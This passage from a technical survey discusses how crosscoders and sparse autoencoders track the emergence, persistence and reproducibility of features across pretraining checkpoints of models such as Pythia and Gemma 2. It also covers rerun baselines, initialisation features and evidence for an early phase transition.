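| 143,000 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **Lifetime** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

P is an emergent feature that appears at step 2,000 and lasts to the end, although it weakens after its peak. Q is an initialisation feature that fades out between steps 2,000 and 5,000. R has a lifetime of 2, but its two checkpoints aren't consecutive, because its norm dips to 0.28 between them. Lifetime counts checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether a feature was present continuously.

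A feature's lifetime also counts checkpoints rather than training time. Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. A feature present from step 0 to step 9,000 has a lifetime of 20, though that span is only about 6% of training. A feature present from step 2,000 to the end has the same lifetime but spans almost 99% of training.

Most emergent features in the paper's largest crosscoder were present at more than 60% of checkpoints. A feature that first passes the threshold at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so features that appeared early mostly stayed until the end or close to it.

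The height of the curve is arbitrary. If we triple all of P's decoder vectors and divide its activations by three, the reconstructions and the penalty stay the same. But P's norm at step 1,000 rises from 0.12 to 0.36, so the feature seems to appear one checkpoint earlier. *Learning to Read Out*, which fits crosscoders to a model's weights, therefore divides each feature's norms by their maximum before classifying its history. Ge and colleagues do the same in their plots, but their formula for lifetime uses the unscaled norm. Dates and lifetimes based on a fixed cut-off would be safer with the rescaled norms.

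A ratio of norms also removes the arbitrary scale. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

‖dᵢ₂‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

The relative norm is near 0 for a feature specific to the first checkpoint, near 1 for one specific to the second, and 0.5 for one equally strong at both. P's relative norm between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is 0.35/0.47, or 0.74. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet with a million features, the relative norms fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each version, and the rest were shared.

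Finally, the norm depends on how researchers scale the activations. Ge and colleagues rescaled every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so the norm measures a feature's share of the activation. If a feature's contribution stays at 2 while the average activation grows from 10 to 40, its norm falls to a quarter of its old value. In a Stanford GPT-2 model, this rescaling made the initialisation features look weaker at the start of training than later on, because the model adds a vector for each token's position and these vectors were very large early in training.

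### Testing the norm against other evidence

Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of web text, books and other sources. The dictionaries had between 6,144 and 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. The researchers also trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings, to find out what is lost by sharing one dictionary across checkpoints.

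The crosscoders explained about as much of the variance in the activations as the SAEs did, with about as many active features per token. At the final checkpoint, their trade-off between the two was slightly better. This is reassuring because each SAE only had to fit one checkpoint. But a crosscoder's encoder receives each token's activations from 32 checkpoints, which may help it identify which features are present. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features at different checkpoints correspond to each other.

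Linear probes test more directly whether the norm measures a feature's presence. For each feature in the 6,144-feature crosscoder, a probe was trained at every checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active, using only that checkpoint's activations. If the norm measures presence, the probe's error should be low where the norm is high. The correlation between error and norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

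That is good evidence that the norm follows separability, and it addresses the worry about the encoder's use of later checkpoints. But the relationship must be much weaker than average for a minority of features. The test also used the smallest dictionary, while most of the paper's detailed results come from the largest. Finally, a correlation can't establish that 0.3 is the right cut-off.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared features' relative decoder norms with their effects on each checkpoint. They trained L1 crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models of about a billion parameters. For four types of subject-verb agreement, they deleted the ten most important features one at a time and measured, as a ratio, how much more each deletion hurt one checkpoint than the other. The rank correlation between this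 ratio and the relative decoder norm averaged 0.787 for Pythia-1B and 0.843 for OLMo-1B.

The weakest result was 0.316, for one type of agreement in Pythia-1B between 128 million and 1 billion tokens. Each test used only ten features, so this one low figure may be noise. But a measure of whether a feature is present can miss large differences in its use, so Bayazit and colleagues built a separate measure based on the features' effects.

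### Unrelated features in one entry, or one concept in several

A crosscoder could put unrelated features into the same entry, say French text at early checkpoints and computer code at late ones. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this. Checkpoints share the entry's activation, so it would fire on both French and code at every checkpoint where its norm was high. French text would add the code direction to the late reconstructions, and code would add the French direction to the early ones. They add that such entries would be hard to interpret, and report that the features they found were interpretable.

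The argument is convincing for unrelated features but less so for related ones. If a feature for the word "people" broadens during training into one for groups of humans, a single crosscoder entry can't match both versions exactly, because it has only one activation pattern for all checkpoints. The crosscoder must either use a compromise pattern or use two entries, with the first fading as the second grows. The JumpReLU threshold adds some flexibility, because weaker inputs can start to activate a feature as its norm rises, but it can't change which inputs activate the feature most.

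Ge and colleagues found concepts spread over several features. In their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, features 66688, 53542 and 42307 all fire on long passages that contain repeated text. Each appears abruptly, lasts for an unbroken series of checkpoints and abruptly disappears, and the three periods don't overlap. Anyone who looked at only one feature would conclude that the model had suddenly learned to detect repeated text and later forgotten it.

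To find out whether this depends on the dictionary, they searched crosscoders of different sizes for features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with feature 53542's. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, whatever the dictionary's size. But in larger dictionaries, more of these features replaced one another over the course of training. The model's ability to detect repeated text therefore seems to have been continuous, while the number of apparent feature births and deaths depended on the dictionary's size.

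Features can split this way because the loss applies its penalty separately at each checkpoint, so three features that take turns incur no more penalty than one that is always present. Splitting lets each dictionary entry fit its own period slightly better. Its only drawback is that it uses extra entries, which are less scarce in a larger dictionary. Ge and colleagues suggest that training refines which inputs activate the feature, and that the separate entries reflect these refinements. If so, the splits contain real information about the model, but they still make feature lifetimes appear too short.

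They describe splitting as rare and found it mostly among features that fire often. But their search could only detect splits in which the direction stayed similar, so it would have missed any that involved a large rotation. Before reporting that a feature died, researchers should check whether another entry with a similar activation pattern took over at the same time.

### Features that only look specific to one model

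Most research on crosscoder errors compares a base model with its chat version. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They classed 3,176 features as "chat-only" because each feature's decoder norm for the base model was at most a fifth of its norm for the chat model. Most of these features turned out not to be specific to the chat model, for two reasons.

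One is complete shrinkage, the problem with weak features derived above. The base model represents the feature less strongly, so the L1 penalty pushes the feature's norm for that model to zero, and the feature ends up in the reconstruction error. The other is latent decoupling, in which other dictionary entries reconstruct the same information for the base model. In the simplest case, the crosscoder replaces one shared feature with a chat-only copy and a base-only copy, which doesn't increase the L1 penalty. A concept can split over time for the same reason.

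Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a method called latent scaling. They take a chat-only feature's activations and its chat direction, and find the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations h:

β = Σ f (d · h) / Σ f² ‖d‖²

The sums run over inputs. Dividing this β by the chat model's β gives a ratio, where a value near 0 indicates a chat-specific feature and a value near 1 a shared one. The same calculation reveals shrinkage when applied to the base model's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

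Their remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest contributions in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalize the norm. Most of the chat-only features it found passed both tests. In one experiment, they added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific by their norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. With L1, ranking features by norm didn't identify the important ones.

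For pretraining, these errors would delay a feature's apparent first appearance or split its history across several dictionary features. Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so their crosscoders are directly exposed to these errors. The tanh penalty used by Ge and colleagues should shrink strong features less, but the problem remains for weak ones, and their repeated-text features show that splitting still happens. Latent scaling would need changing before use here, because it tests for the later model's direction in the earlier model. If a feature had rotated by 90 degrees, β would be about 0 even though the feature was present, a problem that linear probes don't have.

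Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction and overstate what models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a feature shared by two models is penalized twice but also reduces the error twice. If it lowers the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model, its net benefit is 4, compared with 2 for a feature exclusive to one model. When dictionary entries are scarce, they go to shared features. Exclusive features have to cover more inputs to match that benefit, and in real models they fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were harder to interpret. With 32 checkpoints, the same reasoning gives a permanent feature 32 times the benefit of one that exists at a single checkpoint, so crosscoders are probably most likely to miss short-lived features.

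*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard loss overestimates shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially. The paper compared models with different architectures, but the activations of an untrained network and a fully trained one also differ substantially.

Researchers have proposed two remedies for this bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. This reduced the pressure on the remaining features and made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserved some features for each model and fixed their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more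 of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false ones.

Neither remedy is easy to apply to a long series of checkpoints. A feature can be present for any unbroken stretch of the series, and a series of 32 checkpoints has 528 such stretches, so reserving a group of features for each would divide the dictionary into very small parts.

### Costs and assumptions compared with separate dictionaries

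A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder vector for every feature at every checkpoint. For 98,304 features, 768 dimensions and 32 checkpoints, that comes to about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model under study. Memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which Ge and colleagues list as a limitation. With two or three checkpoints, the method needs little compute. Bayazit and colleagues used about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a pair and 12 for a triplet.

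A set of separate SAEs takes about as much computing power to train as a crosscoder if each SAE has as many features as the crosscoder and the number of tokens is the same. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches across the layers of an 18-layer model. The crosscoder made better use of each feature, but in large training runs it needed about twice as much computing power to reach the same loss. Warm starts take much less computing power than either. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders processed 800 million tokens at each of 32 checkpoints, or 25.6 billion activations, while the whole SAE-Track series for Pythia-410M used about 1.1 billion. Researchers can also extend a warm-started series to a new checkpoint, but a crosscoder's encoder takes input from all its checkpoints at once, so they would have to retrain it.

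With separate SAEs, a feature's activation pattern and direction can both change between checkpoints, and the researcher decides afterwards how much change still counts as the same feature. A crosscoder builds this criterion into training by fixing the activation pattern and letting only the direction change, so it is better suited to measuring rotation than to detecting a change of meaning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder couldn't distinguish a new feature from an old one that had begun to fire on different inputs.

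Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis with half the checkpoints and with a different set of texts, and the overall pattern of rising and falling norms was nearly the same. These reruns support conclusions about features as a group, but not about the history of any single feature, which may also depend on the crosscoder's dictionary seed.

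## How much do two dictionaries differ when the model has not changed?

Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on the checkpoint at step 1,000 and another on the checkpoint at step 10,000, and 60% of their features match. If two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different dictionary seeds also match on 60% of their features, the first result is no evidence that the model changed. The agreement between same-checkpoint dictionaries is the rerun baseline. Without it, we can't interpret a claim that a feature appeared, died or drifted.

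### Measuring agreement between reruns

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the two SAEs' features, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this rule.

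Many of the other features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description accurately predicted where it fired. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. In a checkpoint study, the citation feature would have looked like a new, interpretable feature. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

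Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between reruns as a goal and report it routinely. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the cosine similarities of the m pairs:

PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over pairings π of Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token, scored about 0.80 when trained with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The researchers had searched for the training settings with the highest score, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to a typical result.

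An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features recur. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a cut-off of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and used a dictionary twice as wide on a different part of the model. A checkpoint study therefore needs a baseline measured with its own dictionaries and matching rule, rather than one taken from either paper.

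### What recurs from one dictionary to the next

The most detailed measurements come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

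This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, but few features were near the average. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Song and colleagues found the same tendency in Pythia-160M, where the average similarity of matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Unstable features in GPT-2 also responded more often to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable or unstable features. Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction, even though they removed four times as many of them to make up for the lower firing rate.

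Unstable features from different seeds still span similar subspaces. Suppose a model represents several features with directions that all lie in one plane. Two SAEs could learn different directions within that plane and reconstruct the activations about equally well, so their individual features would not match even though both sets spanned the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features. These directions accounted for other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as for that SAE's own.

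The researchers also built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding features into a shared subspace can make them unstable, though the researchers don't claim that it explains all unstable features in real models. In checkpoint studies, a match may therefore fail because the second dictionary divides the same subspace differently.

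Overall reconstruction quality is the easiest property to reproduce. In *Learning to Read Out*, for example, how well dictionaries reconstructed Pythia-160M's readout weights barely changed between seeds. The effect of a single feature is much harder to reproduce. Li (2026) found this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which studied vision encoders, models that turn images into vectors. Li deleted a feature, separately deleted its match from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size.

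Part of the reason is geometric. Let c be the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, ρ the cosine similarity of the features' activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their activation sizes. The relative squared difference between what the two features add to the layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

If two features have identical activations (ρ = r = 1) but a c of only 0.7, the formula gives 0.6, more than twice Li's limit. The percentages may differ in language models, but the formula holds for any SAE with unit-length decoder directions. A pair that just passes the usual cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a feature kept its effect.

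### The influence of training data and dictionary size

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. It measured reconstruction by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model, on a scale where 1 is the original model's performance and 0 is its performance with the activations deleted. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the 5-million-token versions scored on average only 0.007 below the references, but their individual features matched those of the references much less closely.

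| Training tokens | Gemma 2 2B: same partner | Gemma 2 2B: shared | Pythia-160M: same partner | Pythia-160M: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 47.2% | 1.7% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 64.9% | 8.4% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 69.4% | 14.9% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings pair a feature with the same reference feature. "Shared" also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly long before its features stop changing.

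SAEs trained from different seeds might overlap even less than these figures suggest. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same index, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Features with the same index can still respond to different text. In one of these pairs, feature 2,782 fires on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions in the small-data SAE, but on mathematical formatting and code in the reference.

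These results make it hard to guess the baseline for the lineages that Stecher and colleagues built. They trained each SAE for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 64. If each item in a batch was one token, each SAE saw only 256,000 activations, far fewer than any run in the table. But they matched features by activation and kept only those that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens, and frequent features are usually the most reproducible. Their robustness checks appropriately include a replication with independent initial weights.

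When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Dictionary size also affects how much reruns differ, and Song and colleagues used artificial data to show why. With 80 true features and 160 dictionary entries, each SAE matched the true features well, scoring 0.95, but reruns scored only 0.77 against each other. Several entries could represent the same true feature about equally well, and the seed determined which ones the SAE learned. With 800 true features and only 80 entries, reruns scored 0.60 against each other, because no SAE had room for all the true features.

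In real models, nobody knows the true number of features, and the effect of dictionary size is inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that when dictionary size increased from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 14% to 5% at layer 4. If the number of features in a model grows during pretraining, a dictionary of fixed size could fit some checkpoints better than others, so the baseline could change during training.

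The type of SAE also matters, but studies disagree about which type is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support Paulo and Belrose's finding. In their comparison, 81% of features were stable in an L1 SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE with similar sparsity, though the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

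Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that comparisons between dictionaries depend on what researchers randomise. Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the training text fixed, as did Song and colleagues. A checkpoint study that gives each dictionary different text adds another source of disagreement, which neither group's figures include.

Brzozowski and Chung also warn that cosine similarity can overstate how similar directions are when activations have a large mean. In Pythia-160M, the centres of activation clusters had an average similarity of 0.36 to one another. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this to almost zero.

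### Lineages in a model that never changes

If we train seven dictionaries on the same checkpoint and match them in sequence, as if they came from seven different steps, every broken lineage is an error. The earlier calculation of how many lineages survive six matches assumed that errors are independent and equally likely for every feature. At the other extreme, each feature either matches every time or fails every time.

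| Average agreement between reruns | Complete lineages, independent errors | Complete lineages, same features always match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 90% |
| 75% | 18% | 75% |
| 70% | 12% | 70% |
| 42% | 0.5% | 42% |

Real dictionaries fall between these extremes because some features are much easier to find than others. If a feature matches with probability p, it matches six times in a row with probability p⁶. The average of p⁶ over all features is at least as large as the sixth power of the average p, and it is much larger when p is close to 0 or 1 for most features.

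We can estimate the size of this effect from the GPT-2 results. Suppose the stable 52% of features match with probability 0.99, the unstable 10% with probability 0.01, and the remaining 38% with probability 0.62. The average is then the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues measured. About 51% of lineages survive, compared with 18% if every feature matched at the average rate. Assuming independent errors would therefore greatly overestimate how many lineages break, but almost half would still break in a model that never changed.

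The surviving lineages also mostly belong to features that nearly every dictionary finds, which tend to fire more often and contribute more to the model's predictions. So even a frozen model would seem to have a core of long-lived, important features alongside short-lived, minor ones. Researchers who report this pattern in a real training run have to show that it is stronger than the pattern reruns produce.

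The baseline probably also changes most at the start of training. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which is equivalent to a step 0 checkpoint. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones. Automatically generated descriptions could still score well, so interpretable features weren't necessarily reproducible. If only 30% of features match in the first transition and 90% match in each of the next five, 18% of lineages are complete and most of the breaks come in the first transition. This would look like a burst of feature formation early in training, even if many of the breaks came from differences between the dictionaries.

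Chaining matches can cause the opposite error by joining unrelated features. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two accepted matches in a row can connect directions at right angles to each other. Comparing the first and last features of a lineage directly would detect this.

### Agreement that comes from shared starting weights

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, and stabilisation, where runs that start from different weights become more alike. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data led both runs to the same features.

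Archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction from averages of the data, seemed very consistent because every run in the original experiments started with the same decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung trained two of these SAEs on Pythia-160M and measured the distance between their dictionaries as the average of 1 minus each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest counterpart. With the same starting directions, the distance stayed at zero throughout training. With different random starts, it was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

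A warm start reduces rerun noise in the same way, because each dictionary begins with the previous one's features. But it may also keep an old set of features after the model has changed enough that a dictionary trained from scratch would find a different set. SAE-Track's reverse run doesn't rule this out, because its dictionaries also inherit their weights.

Separately trained dictionaries can have a milder version of this problem if researchers use the same dictionary seed at every checkpoint. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another group match features between the layers of Gemma 2. Researchers who compare checkpoints should therefore report whether their dictionaries had different seeds.

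A crosscoder avoids failed matches between checkpoints by sharing each feature's activations across them, but this builds in the assumption that a feature keeps the same meaning throughout training, which may not be true of the model. The features it learns still depend on the dictionary seed, so a second crosscoder might divide the same training history into different features.

### Several dictionary seeds at every checkpoint

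Checkpoint studies need several dictionaries trained at every checkpoint as a control, with different seeds but the same text and settings. Researchers can then use the same rule to match features within and between checkpoints. Suppose reruns share 80% of their features at each of two checkpoints, and dictionaries from different checkpoints share 60%. If dictionary errors are unrelated to changes in the model, about 60/80, or 75%, of the features persisted. With only one dictionary per checkpoint, researchers would have reported that 40% of features disappeared, when the better estimate is 25%.

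Extra seeds also help to date individual features. If a feature has a reappearance rate of 75%, a single dictionary for an earlier checkpoint would miss it 25% of the time even if the model already had it, but three independent dictionaries would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. For a feature with a reappearance rate of 5%, all three would miss it 86% of the time, so its absence would be very weak evidence that the model lacked it. Researchers could instead fit a linear probe for that feature at the earlier checkpoint, or check whether the subspace around it was already there.

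This control multiplies the amount of training required. Stecher and colleagues needed 28 SAEs per model to cover seven checkpoints and four layers, so five seeds would require 140. With warm starts, each seed needs its own complete series, because branches from a single first dictionary would share its features. With crosscoders, researchers have to retrain the whole crosscoder for each seed and check whether matching features have similar norm curves.

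Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. They did this only for finished models, but doing the same at each checkpoint would remove many unreliable features before researchers start matching features across checkpoints.

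## When do features first appear?

The features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia fall into two groups. Initialisation features are present at step 0, when the weights are random. Emergent features appear later, and most begin to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Plots of the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features over training show both groups, for both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

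### Initialisation and emergent features

The norms of initialisation features drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually for the rest of training. Emergent features reach their highest norms at many different steps, and some appear only late in training.

Most emergent features in the largest crosscoder had appeared by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, even if they peaked much later. They were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, and a feature absent before step 1,000 could reach that share only if its norm passed the cut-off by step 2,000. The true share of features that appeared this early may be lower, because crosscoders favour long-lived features.

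Ge and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. Most of the middle layers had the same pattern as layer 6, which they studied in detail. In the first two layers, however, most features were initialisation features.

The relative size of the two groups depends heavily on how researchers build the dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* used the same crosscoder design on readout weights, and 24% of the features in its main Pythia-1B dictionary were strong early in training and then decayed. In a second dictionary, fitted to 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, only 0.02% did. The shorter time range doesn't explain the difference, because 25% of the main dictionary's features still showed this pattern when the researchers ignored everything before step 256. Raising the sparsity weight from 0.3 to 1.8 also reduced the share of early-decaying features,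 from about 46% to 7% in a Pythia-160M dictionary with 8,192 features.

The crosscoders for activations probably have the same problem. Their checkpoints include steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the model barely changes between them. A feature that describes the random network reduces the reconstruction error at all six, so training strongly favours including it. Ge and colleagues' rerun with every second checkpoint didn't test this, because it kept the same balance of early and late checkpoints. There is good evidence that initialisation features exist, but the number found depends partly on the choice of checkpoints.

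### Why random weights produce features

A dictionary can find features in an untrained network because the network's input already has structure. Each token has an embedding, a vector that the model looks up whenever the token occurs. At step 0 these vectors are random, and random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is usually between −0.1 and 0.1, and the highest similarity between one token and 50,000 others is typically only about 0.15. A feature that points along the embedding of "century" and fires at a similarity of 0.5 or more will therefore fire only on "century".

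The layers that follow don't erase this information, because each adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the embedding in the sum. Random projections also roughly preserve the angles between vectors. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a simple argument for the linear case. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

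Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The sparse list z is the same as before, and only the directions have changed, so a dictionary can still recover it.

Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. The SAEs reconstructed the output almost as sparsely when the input was Gaussian noise as when it contained sparse features. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of their input or add to it.

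Their main experiment tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality can distinguish a trained model from a random one. They trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on their step 0 checkpoints, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they ran the trained models with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token occurred.

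For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on text that activates the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the feature fires on highlighted tokens. The trained and random models often received similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, which fits an earlier result for one-layer transformers in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The control's low scores suggest that the random models' high scores come from token identity, but the comparison is imperfect because the control had trained weights.

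The example features are consistent with this. At step 0, one feature in layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, in layer 4, fires on "papers" in phrases about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. The automatic description of the "trainers" feature begins with nouns for people who train others, which makes the feature sound much more abstract than it is.

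Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and grows as the feature responds to more. It increased from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low across layers in random models. Only the trained models had many features that fired on a wide range of tokens and still matched their descriptions.

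A clear description of a feature is not evidence that training produced it. A feature found at step 0 shouldn't be called learned, because it comes from the tokeniser, the text and the architecture. This also explains why initialisation features dominate the first two layers of Pythia-160M, where activations are still close to the token embeddings. Training may later give such a feature a function, but its persistence alone doesn't show this. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on random models find everything that SAEs on trained models find.

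### Token frequencies before sparse features

The training loss falls fastest in the first few hundred steps, before most emergent features appear. Ge and colleagues propose that the model fits simple frequencies during this period, which they call the statistical learning phase. A feature learning phase follows, in which sparse features reduce the loss further.

The simplest frequencies are unigrams, which give how often each token occurs, and bigrams, which give how often each token follows another. To compare the model's predictions P with the frequencies Q in real text, Ge and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

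KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over tokens x, and the result is 0 when P and Q are identical. For bigrams, both distributions depend on the preceding token. If "the" follows "of" 60% of the time and "a" does 40% of the time, a model that gives each a probability of 50% has a divergence of about 0.02.

Using 10 million tokens of text, Ge and colleagues found that both divergences fell rapidly to low values early in training in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. A model that has learned much more than unigram and bigram frequencies also has low divergences, so the training loss is better evidence of what a model has learned. When the divergences levelled off, the loss was close to the entropy of the unigram and bigram distributions, which is the lowest loss a model can reach from these frequencies alone. The model's predictions at that point therefore used little besides these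 frequencies, on average.

Bigram prediction requires only the identity of the current token, which the activations contain from step 0. That may be why so few new features appear in the first phase.

Learning token frequencies might also explain the dip at step 128. A model can predict the same frequencies everywhere by adding the same vector to every activation. Ge and colleagues' norms measure a feature's share of the activation, so the norms of the initialisation features would shrink as this shared vector grew. The feature collapse that Xu and colleagues saw in a small Stanford GPT-2, where nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction, could be an extreme case of this. Neither paper makes this connection, but researchers could check it by measuring the average activation at step 128.

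### The fall and rise of feature dimensionality

Ge and colleagues also measured how much room the features take up in activation space. They adapted a formula from *Toy Models of Superposition* for the dimensionality of feature i at one checkpoint:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to every other has a dimensionality of 1. Two features with identical decoder vectors, both at right angles to the rest, have 0.5 each. The total across all features can't exceed the number of dimensions available. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each has 0.4, so the total reaches the limit of 2. If all five pointed the same way, each would have 0.2 and the total would be 1.

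In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of the features fell and then rose around the time emergent features appeared. It eventually reached about 70% of the 768 dimensions in the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M. The share was lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because 32,768 features were too few for a model of that width. Ge and colleagues conclude that the initialisation features start loosely packed and then crowd together, which makes room for the emergent ones.

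The rise is weak evidence for a separate phase. Features with norms near zero add almost nothing to the total, so it tends to grow whenever new features gain strength in unused directions, and the rise partly reflects the appearance of emergent features. The fall is more informative because multiplying every norm by the same factor leaves the total unchanged. The initialisation features therefore can't have caused the fall just by shrinking at the same rate. Their directions must have come to overlap more, or their norms must have become less equal.

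### How strong is the evidence for a phase transition?

The norms, the dimensionality and a sharp turn in feature directions all point to a change around step 1,000. But all three come from the same decoder vectors, so they aren't independent evidence.

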